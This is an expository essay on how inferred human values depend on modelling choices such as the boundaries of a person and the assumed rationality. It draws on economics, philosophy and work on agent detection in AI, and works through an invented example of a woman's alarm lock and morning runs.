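# How inferred human values depend on the theory used to infer them

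## Reading a person's values off their behaviour

Inferring someone's values means working out what they want, mostly from what they do and say. Economists use purchases as evidence, and computer scientists use recorded actions. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that people don't carry a list of values in their heads for others to find. A human being is a collection of atoms that acts like something with aims only within a fairly narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Steiner calls attributing values to it "a theory-laden act of inference", and named two choices that someone must make first, which are which atoms belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times.

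Steiner's view allows that people value things in the ordinary sense. If a host offers crisps or an apple and the guest asks for the apple, the host has learned something about the guest. But Steiner denied that there is a single correct set of values behind such answers, against which every estimate could be judged right or wrong. Discussions of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to drift away from what people care about once someone optimises for it, usually assume that such a set exists.

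### What the inference is for

Much behaviour can be predicted without knowing people's values. A shop that knows what its customers bought last winter can make a decent guess at what they will buy this winter, if prices hold steady. Prediction is harder when a situation has no precedent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used Danish drivers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what they want from their cars, then computed what the same drivers would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would bring in more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide and leave most Danes better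 off.

The results of a reform could show that the figures for revenue and emissions were wrong. The claim that drivers are better off is harder to test, because it means better off by the preferences the model attributes to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds a difficulty raised by the economist Amartya Sen, which is that people also choose out of commitment, custom and concern for others. Someone may buy a small car to help the climate and be less comfortable in it every day. So if preferences are tied closely to choices, we can't assume that satisfying them makes the chooser better off.

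Computer scientists met the problem in tasks that have no score to learn from. The rules of chess supply a score, so a program can learn the game by playing against itself, but nobody has a score for a clean table or a well scrambled egg. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty: a useful AI system must act on people's preferences, and people find those hard to write down. Value learning aims to have a machine infer them from evidence instead. The largest published case that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

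### The parts of a model of a person

Both disciplines build their models from much the same parts. A policy is the known or assumed rule for what a person does in each situation, or how likely they are to do it. (Economists usually use the word for taxes and regulations.) A reward function gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's skill and biases. For a chess player, the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the planner is the way the player looks ahead, and the policy is the resulting choice of moves.

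Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a person's values from their behaviour. It assumes a model of how the person plans, normally one that plans well, and solves for a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour. But an observer who sees only a losing move in a game can't tell whether it came from a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that even a preference for simpler models does not rule out the second explanation.

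Modelling a person this way means taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which is predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The stance can work even on things that want nothing. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the economist Paul Samuelson's 1970 Nobel lecture, points out that a physicist can describe a falling apple as following the path that minimises a certain quantity. The description is accurate and sometimes useful, but nobody concludes from it that the apple is trying to do anything. Similarly, a reward function's fit to a person's behaviour is not alone evidence that the person wants what it rewards.

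### Revealed preference

Samuelson spent much of his early career asking what it adds to say that somebody is maximising something. By his account, the theory of utility had almost no content in the early 1930s. Economists held that people act to get the most satisfaction. When asked what satisfaction was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them most. Samuelson remarked that the term "satisfaction" explained nothing, and that removing it left only the claim that "people do what they do".

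His solution, published in 1938, was revealed preference. He treated a person as preferring what they choose over what they could have chosen, and asked which patterns of choice would contradict that. Suppose bread costs 1 and coffee 2, and a shopper spends 10 on two loaves and four coffees. The shopper could instead have bought four loaves and two coffees for 8. The next month the prices have swapped, and the shopper spends 10 on four loaves and two coffees, although the old basket would have cost only 8. The shopper has now chosen each basket over the other when they could afford either, which is inconsistent with any fixed ranking of baskets. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids this pattern. If p¹ and p² are the two sets of prices and q¹ and q² are the baskets bought at them, the axiom requires that p¹·q² < p¹·q¹ and p²·q¹ < p²·q² never both hold.

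This made the theory testable. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson also wanted to use it to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off. If the consumer can still afford the old basket at the new prices but chooses a different one, the theory counts them as better off.

But the two shopping trips contradict each other only if one person made both and had the same tastes each time. If the shopper stopped liking coffee between the two months, or a different member of the household shopped each time, there is no contradiction. The prices and baskets are the same in every case. Even this simple example raises Steiner's two questions, about who the person is and what to do with their changes of mind.

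Samuelson originally proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports that most economists did not go that far, though many still hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Their opponents, including the philosopher Daniel Hausman, take preferences to be mental states that help to cause choices. One of their better arguments is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student who chooses a law degree does so because of what she thinks it will lead to. If she is wrong about that, we can infer little from her choice about what she wants until we also know what she expected, and we cannot infer both from the choice alone.

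### What "theory-laden" means

A finding is theory-laden when it depends on assumptions that the data do not supply. The term comes from the philosophy of science. Norwood Russell Hanson used it in a 1958 book that asks whether Johannes Kepler, who held that the earth goes round the sun, and Tycho Brahe, who held that the sun goes round the earth, see the same thing in the east at dawn. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but what each already believes shapes what he takes himself to be watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) makes the same point about instruments. A nurse who reads 39 degrees off a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever relies on claims about how the thermometer responds to a body. If those claims are false, the reading does not support that conclusion, even if the nurse has never thought about them.

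Relying on theoretical assumptions need not be a defect. True assumptions do no harm, and without any assumptions the reading is only a number. People with conflicting theories can also share data. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier ran the same test on samples of gas and recorded the same water levels. Priestley took the levels as a measure of phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things release, while Lavoisier took them as a measure of oxygen. Similarly, two people studying a third can often agree on everything she did but disagree about what she wanted.

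About fifty years before Hanson, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why such disagreements are hard to settle. He argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. For example, Otto Wiener tried to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied that certain bands of light and dark should appear, and they did not. But Wiener's prediction also depended on the assumption that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and Henri Poincaré showed that anyone willing to give up that assumption could keep Neumann's claim. The experiment showed that the group of hypotheses contained an error, but not which hypothesis was wrong.

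Someone who says they want to save money but spends it may want savings less than they say, or may want them just as much and be bad at saving. An observer surprised by the spending can keep their view of what the person values by changing their view of how well the person acts on those values, or the reverse.

Duhem himself might have objected to this use of his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, when his contemporaries extended it to history and theology, he allowed that there was something in it but kept his own conclusions to physics. Extending it to values therefore needs a separate justification, and there is a fairly good one. A physicist who distrusts a thermometer can compare it with other instruments, but checking how closely a person's choices follow their wants requires some other way to learn what they want. The obvious way is to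 ask them. But their answer can be treated either as a report from someone with a special view of their own mind or as more behaviour to interpret, and we can't tell from the answer alone which is right.

### From choices to a number

The most common assumption about how well people choose is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality in machine learning. It means that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(λU), where U is how much they want the option and λ is how reliably they choose better options. At λ = 0 they pick at random, and as λ grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

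With two options the formula becomes simple. Let Δ be how much more a person wants to go running than to stay in bed. Then

P(run) = 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)),

and, if p is the share of mornings on which the person runs, solving for Δ gives

Δ = ln(p/(1−p))/λ.

If λ = 1, someone who runs on three mornings out of four has Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. If λ = 2, the same behaviour gives a Δ of about 0.55. The formula uses only the difference between the values of the two options, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted behaviour. This is an example of what Rawat and Rust call the identification problem, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

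If someone always chose the option they preferred, an observer could tell which option that was but not how strongly they preferred it. Under the formula, the observer can infer the strength from how often the person makes exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this for people who are still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the learner's best option, but no method guarantees a good estimate of how much the learner wants the others. A simple count of past choices is enough for a good estimate if the learner's choices follow the noisy formula, with estimates of reward that improve over time.

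Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately. Economists assume that the person always takes the best option but knows things the observer does not, while computer scientists assume that the person sometimes fails to take it. Suppose a commuter cycles on three days out of four and otherwise takes the bus. An economist would infer that the bus was the right choice on those days, because of a sore knee or a heavy parcel, while a computer scientist would treat them as lapses. Δ is 1.10 either way, but an assistant that steered the commuter back to the bicycle would be helping if the bus days were lapses and interfering if the bus was the right choice. Neither interpretation covers systematic errors, such as being swayed by the wording of a question, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the formula largely for that reason.

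From here on, this report uses an invented example. Mara sets an alarm for 6:00 on 30 evenings, intending to get up and run. On 10 of those evenings she also switches on a lock that stops her from silencing the alarm, and she runs on 9 of the following mornings. On the other 20 mornings she can silence the alarm, and she runs on 4. With λ = 1, the 20 mornings without the lock give Δ = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The negative value means that, by this measure, Mara wants to stay in bed more than she wants to run.

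The arithmetic takes a line. The decisions that come before it take longer, and an earlier draft of Steiner's essay, which a reader quoted in a comment, had a fuller list of them than the two in the final version. Steiner held there that no one way of making these choices has a special claim to be right, and that different ways can lead to very different values:

1. The state of the environment. People want different things in different surroundings, and an observer has to pick the surroundings in which to take the reading.
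2. The physical system. Something has to count as the person whose values these are, and the rest as the world around them.
3. The method of inference. Noisy rationality is one candidate, with λ still to set.
4. The handling of conflicts, both between one statement or choice and another and between tendencies that pull the person in opposite directions.
5. Extrapolation. People who want to use the result will carry it into situations that the person has never met, where there is no behaviour to check it against.

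## Which matter counts as part of the person

Steiner's question about which atoms belong to the person can be taken literally. Mara sheds skin all day. Each flake loosens gradually, and for a while nobody could say whether it is still part of her. The same goes for the water she has just swallowed. Everything that is clearly part of Mara, together with any selection of the doubtful atoms, is as good a candidate for being Mara as any other such combination. Even a hundred doubtful atoms give 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30.

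The philosopher Peter Unger set out this puzzle in 1980, with clouds as the main example, and called it the problem of the many. Squires (2024) restates it and lists human beings alongside clouds and stones.

### One person or millions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* lists eight claims about a cloud that each look true but cannot all be true. For Mara, the important ones are that there is a person in the bed, that there is only one, that each selection of atoms makes up a different object, and that anything differing from a person by a few atoms of skin is a person too.

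Philosophers have tried giving up most of these. Unger originally gave up the person, concluding that there are no people, clouds or stones. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, he was later embarrassed by those arguments and took human existence as a fact that philosophy has to start from. A few philosophers accept that there are millions of people where we count one, and say that we ignore the rest, much as someone who says "there's no beer" is ignoring the beer in the shops. Ned Markosian holds that only one of the selections makes up an object, and that nothing explains why it is that one. Terence Horgan had already objected that unexplained facts of this kind are not credible. Peter Geach, whose example was a cat, held that the candidates are different lumps of tissue but the same cat. Critics answer that the same cat can't both include a certain hair and lack it.

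*Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999) offers two solutions to the problem of the many and accepts both. A cat called Tibbles is shedding a thousand hairs, so at least 1,001 overlapping things on the mat are candidates for being the cat. The first solution is that the word "cat" applies to exactly one of them, but nobody has decided which, and nobody needs to. Lewis counts a sentence as true if it is true under every way of deciding, and "there is one cat on the mat" meets that test. The second solution is that all the candidates are cats, but they overlap so nearly completely that we count them as one in everyday contexts. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (López de Sa 2014) argues against the first solution and defends the second.

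We can infer Mara's values without settling this dispute. The noisy formula uses the share of mornings on which a person runs, and all the candidates for Mara leave the bed together. They therefore run on the same 4 of the 20 mornings without the lock, and each gets a Δ of −1.39. By Lewis's test, it is true that Mara's choices favour staying in bed, because this holds for every candidate.

Two philosophers have found this lockstep troubling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hud Hudson's example, in which a woman called Charlie raises her arm and millions of near-copies raise theirs. Normally, if two people could never act differently, we would say that at most one of them was acting freely. This is awkward for anyone who believes both that the near-copies exist and that people have free will, but it does not change the estimate.

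Unger doubts that the near-copies would choose alike. He imagines choosing to picture a horse, a cat or a dog, with no strong leaning towards any. He argues that if billions of overlapping people each have a real power to choose, their choices are independent. It would then be an astounding coincidence if nearly all of them pictured a cat, and millions should picture dogs instead. Unger finds both outcomes absurd. He takes this as support for dualism, the view that a person is a single non-physical thing that interacts with a body, though he admits he can't yet believe it.

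The claim that the candidates choose independently is doubtful. If choosing is something that neurons do, then candidates that differ only by a flake of skin share all the neurons involved, so they can't choose differently. Unger would probably answer that this isn't real choice, since he has argued elsewhere that a purely physical being could not really choose. But even if he is right, an observer who infers values from behaviour will attribute the same choice to every candidate, because there is only one record of what they did. In a later version of the example, Unger pictures a dog and writes that down, and the observer has only that sentence, however many of the candidates were picturing horses.

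Lewis's test also helps show when a boundary matters. Fred's house has an attached garage, and nobody has decided whether "Fred's house" includes it. It is true either way that a famous architect designed the house, but anyone who gives its floor area must first decide whether to count the garage. Lewis conceded that, unlike the cats, the house with the garage and the house without it are not almost identical. He also thought it odd to leave a word undecided between very different meanings, such as a river bank and a bank that holds money.

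### Larger pieces

A model's boundary is the line between a person and their surroundings. It could go around part of a brain, a whole body, a body and its tools, a body and a drug, or a household. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent allows many plausible boundaries. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it. They also point out that changing the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best for the agent.

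For some patients, drawing the boundary of the person smaller than the body is a serious option. Surgeons have relieved some people's epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Unger describes a simplified version of the experiments that followed. A patient reaches behind a screen and feels a cube with her right hand and a sphere with her left. Asked what she felt, she writes with both hands at once, "cube" with the right and "sphere" with the left, and shows no sign of conflict. Unger asks how many people are having experiences here. An observer interested in values could ask the patient to point to the shape she likes better, and might get two records of choice from one body.

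Treating a household as one person risks merging people who want different things. If two people take turns shopping, their household can look irrational even though each of them has always chosen consistently.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that the skin, where most people would put the boundary of the person, has no special importance. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. Turning it in the head takes about 1,000. If an implant in the player's brain did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers hold that we should then say the same of the button and the screen, because the only obvious difference is that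 they are outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there, even though nothing inside his body would have been different.

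Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of the mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when what it contains is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They are less sure about the last condition, conscious acceptance, because people may acquire beliefs without it. They also allow that some cases will have no definite answer. Nearly all their examples are beliefs. In an unusually interdependent couple, for instance, one partner might hold some of the other's beliefs. But they also suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires.

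One objection is that someone could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that she doesn't lose her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk. Another objection is that Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto, which is the point in dispute.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker from the fact that it is closely connected to the thinker. They open with a joke about this inference, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves are closely connected to the muscles they control without being part of them. Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a thing is part of a thinker depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it.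 They propose that thinking must involve representations that, unlike words and stop signs, don't get their meaning from convention. They also argue that brains process information in a way of their own, which is why a brain can recognise a face in poor light and a DVD player can't. They conclude from the evidence that thinking takes place only in brains, though it could have been otherwise.

Clark objected that people can think by imagining overlapping circles, as in a Venn diagram, and that convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa replied that convention gives circles on paper their meaning, but that this doesn't settle how a mental image gets its meaning. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark maintains that their objections fail. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological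 and nonbiological parts as basic to human nature.

Adams and Aizawa are right that a close connection proves little by itself. But Clark and Chalmers also rely on what the notebook does for Otto. Ruling out the notebook requires a theory of what thinking is, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established one. Their own proposal also wouldn't put the boundary at the skin. If a person is only the part that thinks, Mara's stiff legs are part of her surroundings, just as the cold outside is.

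### Mara's lock

Mara switched on the lock on 10 evenings and ran on 9 of the mornings that followed. With λ = 1, those mornings give

Δ = ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20.

If the lock is part of Mara, this is how much she wants to run when she is complete, so to speak. On the other 20 mornings a part of her was missing. If the lock is part of her surroundings, she is the same person on all 30 mornings and has the same liking for running, which the mornings without the lock put at −1.39. The lock has then made staying in bed less attractive, because the alarm goes on ringing. The size of that cost is the difference between the two figures:

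2.20 − (−1.39) ≈ 3.58,

where the last digit comes from the unrounded values. Moving the boundary has turned a cost that the surroundings impose into something Mara wants.

Both models predict that Mara will run on about nine mornings in ten with the lock and about one in five without it, so observing more mornings could not decide between them. But suppose an assistant is considering whether to disable the lock. If the lock belongs to her surroundings, disabling it spares Mara a penalty of 3.58 and lets her do what she prefers, but if it is part of her, the assistant is tampering with Mara. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

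An observer who doesn't know about the lock would pool all 30 mornings. Mara ran on 13 of them, which gives Δ = ln(13/17) = −0.27, close to indifference. This figure depends on how often she used the lock. If she had used it on 20 evenings instead of 10, and had responded to it in the same way, she would have run on 20 of the 30 mornings and the estimate would be +0.69. The estimate would change sign even though she would be no keener on running, either with the lock or without it.

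The lock is a doubtful case by Clark and Chalmers's own criteria. It is within reach every evening, and Mara consciously approves of it when she switches it on. But she uses it only one evening in three, and she may not approve of it at six in the morning. (Whether Mara in the evening and Mara in the morning should count as one person is a question about boundaries in time.) The lock also differs from a notebook because it removes an option and gives her no information.

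If she used the lock every evening, it would meet their first criterion much better, but an observer would have no mornings without it for comparison. The observer would see her run nine times out of ten and could not tell how much of that was due to the lock. Danish car taxes caused the same difficulty because they hardly ever changed. The more constantly a person relies on a tool, the stronger the case for counting it as part of them, but the less their behaviour shows about what they would do without it.

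Putting the boundary at the skin also affects which values are inferred. Suppose that Mara has no lock but on 10 evenings takes a pill that makes it easier to get up, and that she runs on 9 of the following mornings. Because the pill is inside her body, a model with its boundary at the skin implies that she wants to run on those mornings, with a Δ of +2.20. For the lock, the same model implies that she wants to stay in bed and that something is stopping her. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently. For example, the pill might change how running feels, while the lock only makes bed unpleasant. But those reasons depend on how the pill and the lock work, which can't be determined from a record of 9 runs in 10 mornings.

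Even the 3.58 is only accurate if the evenings when Mara chooses to use the lock are otherwise like the evenings when she doesn't. If she tends to use it when she is already looking forward to the run, some of the difference comes from her mood. If she saves it for evenings when she expects to struggle, the figure understates the lock's effect. An experimenter could get a better estimate by switching the lock on at random, but that still wouldn't show whether the lock is part of her.

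### Finding a human-sized piece

So far the observer has known to look roughly in and around one human body, but a machine that learns from data may not know this. Steiner raised this problem about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a machine tries to help a person achieve a goal that only the person knows at the outset. The scheme assumes that an agent produces the machine's data, but Steiner pointed out that the entire universe produces it. The record of Mara's mornings depends on her, and also on the weather, the neighbour's dog and the company that designed the alarm. If the machine can model only a small part of all this, that part is not guaranteed to match the boundaries of a human being. A more capable machine might model Mara and the alarm company as a single agent and try to help that combined agent.

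Training the machine to predict better might not solve this. The model that predicts best might not contain people at all, just as a complete physical description of Mara's bedroom would not need to mention her. Steiner doubted that limited computing power would force the machine to represent people and their wants, even though doing so is an efficient way to predict people. The psychological models that people use have changed over history, which suggests that there is more than one efficient way. He concluded that the machine would need information from humans about how humans think of each other. Causal and statistical tests for where an agent ends are meant to need less of this information.

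One could also look for the values of something much larger than a person. Natural selection shaped people's taste for sugar and their interest in sex, and one could model evolution as the agent, with the spread of genes as its goal and human beings as its means. A couple who use contraception would then be a failure of the system, whereas on the usual view they are getting what they want. Hardly anyone who sets out to learn values wants to learn evolution's. But Steiner observed that choosing humans over evolution is much like a meta-preference, a preference about how preferences should be inferred and combined. A machine that starts from humans can learn further meta-preferences from them, and Mara may well have a view on whether the lock is part of her. But it can't learn from them that humans were the right place to start, because it would already have to be treating their opinions as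 the ones that count.

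## Formal tests for where an agent ends

A mathematical test for agents could let a machine take a record of everything that happened in Mara's street, pick out the people, and learn whether the lock belongs to Mara, without anyone having told it what a person is. Researchers have proposed several tests that go some way towards this, but all of them need somebody to supply something in advance, in some cases the agent's boundary.

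### Moving a step across the line

The boundary problem also arises for programs that have nothing to do with people. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. Programmers usually shrink the picture before the learning part of the program receives it. They can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player without changing what the program does. But the choice changes the optimal value function, which gives the reward that the best possible player could expect from each situation. The situations are shrunken pictures if the shrinking is part of the game, and full-sized pictures if it is part of the player.

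Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which a learner encounters equally often. Only one action is available, and its reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B, so it can only estimate 0.5 for both. If we treat this limitation as part of the learner, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is always off by 0.5. If we treat it as part of the environment, there is only one situation, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the estimate is exactly right.

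In this simple case, the standard theory guarantees the learner an average reward of at least

v* − 2√e,

where v* is the best achievable average and e is the mean squared error of the best available estimate. The value of v* is 0.5 under both boundaries. If the blindness belongs to the environment, e is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If it belongs to the learner, e is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is worthless because the rewards never go below zero. The learner actually receives 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one thing to do.

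Jiang solved this by restating the theory's assumptions so that they refer to situations only through the estimates the learner can form. The guarantee is then 0.5 wherever the boundary is drawn, but this does not show which boundary is correct. The solution also assumes that everyone knows the reward from the start. Somebody inferring Mara's values does not know it, and moving the lock across the boundary changes the inferred reward from −1.39 to +2.20.

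### Adapting to a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Only an agent would change its policy to suit. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

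Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

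and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. Now suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left. Making the ice so treacherous that p falls to 0.25, with q back at 0.9, has the same effect. Because the mouse changes its behaviour when the consequences change, it passes the test.

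Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the mouse's response to changes in the cheese is evidence that it wants cheese for its own sake.

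The procedure takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on all of them, and produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues proved that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes. The proof therefore doesn't cover a mouse that wants the cheese but, out of habit, keeps going right. Relying on the proof to identify people as agents also means assuming something about how well people choose.

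Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on what the observer includes with it. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, so it fails. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Similarly, most programs that learn by trial and error usually fail on their own once training ends, while the training process that produced them passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

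Humans pass the test on their own, because they can usually adapt once someone tells them what has changed. But some human behavior is like the thermostat's. Someone who flinches at a loud noise would keep flinching even if it made things worse, although natural selection might remove the reflex over many generations. The reflex therefore fails the test on its own but could pass if evolution were included in the system. The definition does not determine how much of a system's history to count as part of the system.

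The number of agents the procedure finds also depends on which variables are in the model. A common type of learning program combines a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which takes the action with the highest prediction. If the model has variables for both parts, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so neither has the reward as its goal. With fewer variables, the procedure finds a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. In the published version of their paper, which Abel and colleagues quote, they acknowledge that finding an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

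### Scoring goal-directedness

Two of the researchers behind this test later helped write *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which criticises it. The paper points out that the test needs someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", and that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same model of a mouse with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them.

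Their replacement needs no such labels. It measures how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The observer models the mouse as noisily rational, with whatever λ fits best. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is

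0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the score measures how much the cheese helps to explain the mouse's behaviour, not whether the mouse gets any.

MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score is still "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. If the observer records the lock, and allows Mara's wants to differ with and without it, her 30 mornings score 0.25. If the observer doesn't know about the lock, the only data left is that she ran on 13 of the 30 mornings. The score is then 0.009, almost the same as for someone tossing a coin. Neither figure is very informative, because with so few variables the score mostly reflects how regular her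 behaviour is. In the extreme case MacDermott and colleagues give, anything that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does.

One of their experiments also bears on which goal an observer would infer. They simulated a program that had to walk past a cliff to a goal, then enlarged the goal from one square to four. The program's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when the researchers used the measure to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to be aiming only for those, and an observer who trusted the best fit would have concluded that the other squares had no value to it.

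### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett's intentional stance, but they calculate the probability that a thing is an agent. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each possibility a probability of one half. Afterwards,

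P(agent) = G/(G + D),

where G is how probable the observed behaviour is for an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is how probable it is for a device, averaged over the possible rules.

A falling stone counts as a device because saying that it wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola on the way. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of all its weights. The thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, there are no borderline cases, and the thermostat does not count as an agent unless its designers are included in the system being tested.

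The calculation starts from what Orseau and colleagues call "a clearly identified system", so it can't find the boundary. Someone must also supply the goals and rules to average over, and the result can be very sensitive to them. For example, Mara's 30 mornings can be analysed with two possible goals, running and staying in bed, and a rival device that has one fixed but unknown chance of running when the lock is on and another when it is off. Orseau and colleagues' formulas then give a probability of 0.3 per cent that Mara is an agent. Adding a third possible goal, avoiding whatever is most unpleasant at the time, raises the probability to 46 per cent. This goal means getting up if the alarm won't stop and staying in bed if it will. With the original two goals and no record of the lock, the probability is exactly 50 per cent, because the rule and the goals then predict her behaviour equally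 well.

That last result illustrates one of Kenton and colleagues' objections. When a system has only a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that a goal can't make the description shorter. Their other objection is that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. This problem is more serious because watching the rock for longer wouldn't fix it. Kenton and colleagues avoid it only by requiring experiments that change the consequences of a system's actions, and an observer who has only a record of somebody's life can't run them.

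Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead of comparing predictions or responses to experiments. They ask whether its physical states can stand for beliefs that change as probability theory requires, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. An agent with false beliefs can pass, as long as the beliefs are consistent and it acts on them. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer has already separated the system from the rest of the universe, and they acknowledge that doing so might need its own definition.

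### Statistical boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, statistically speaking. Writing μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it by the condition

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

For anyone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside. A brain's blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacterium's includes its cell membrane.

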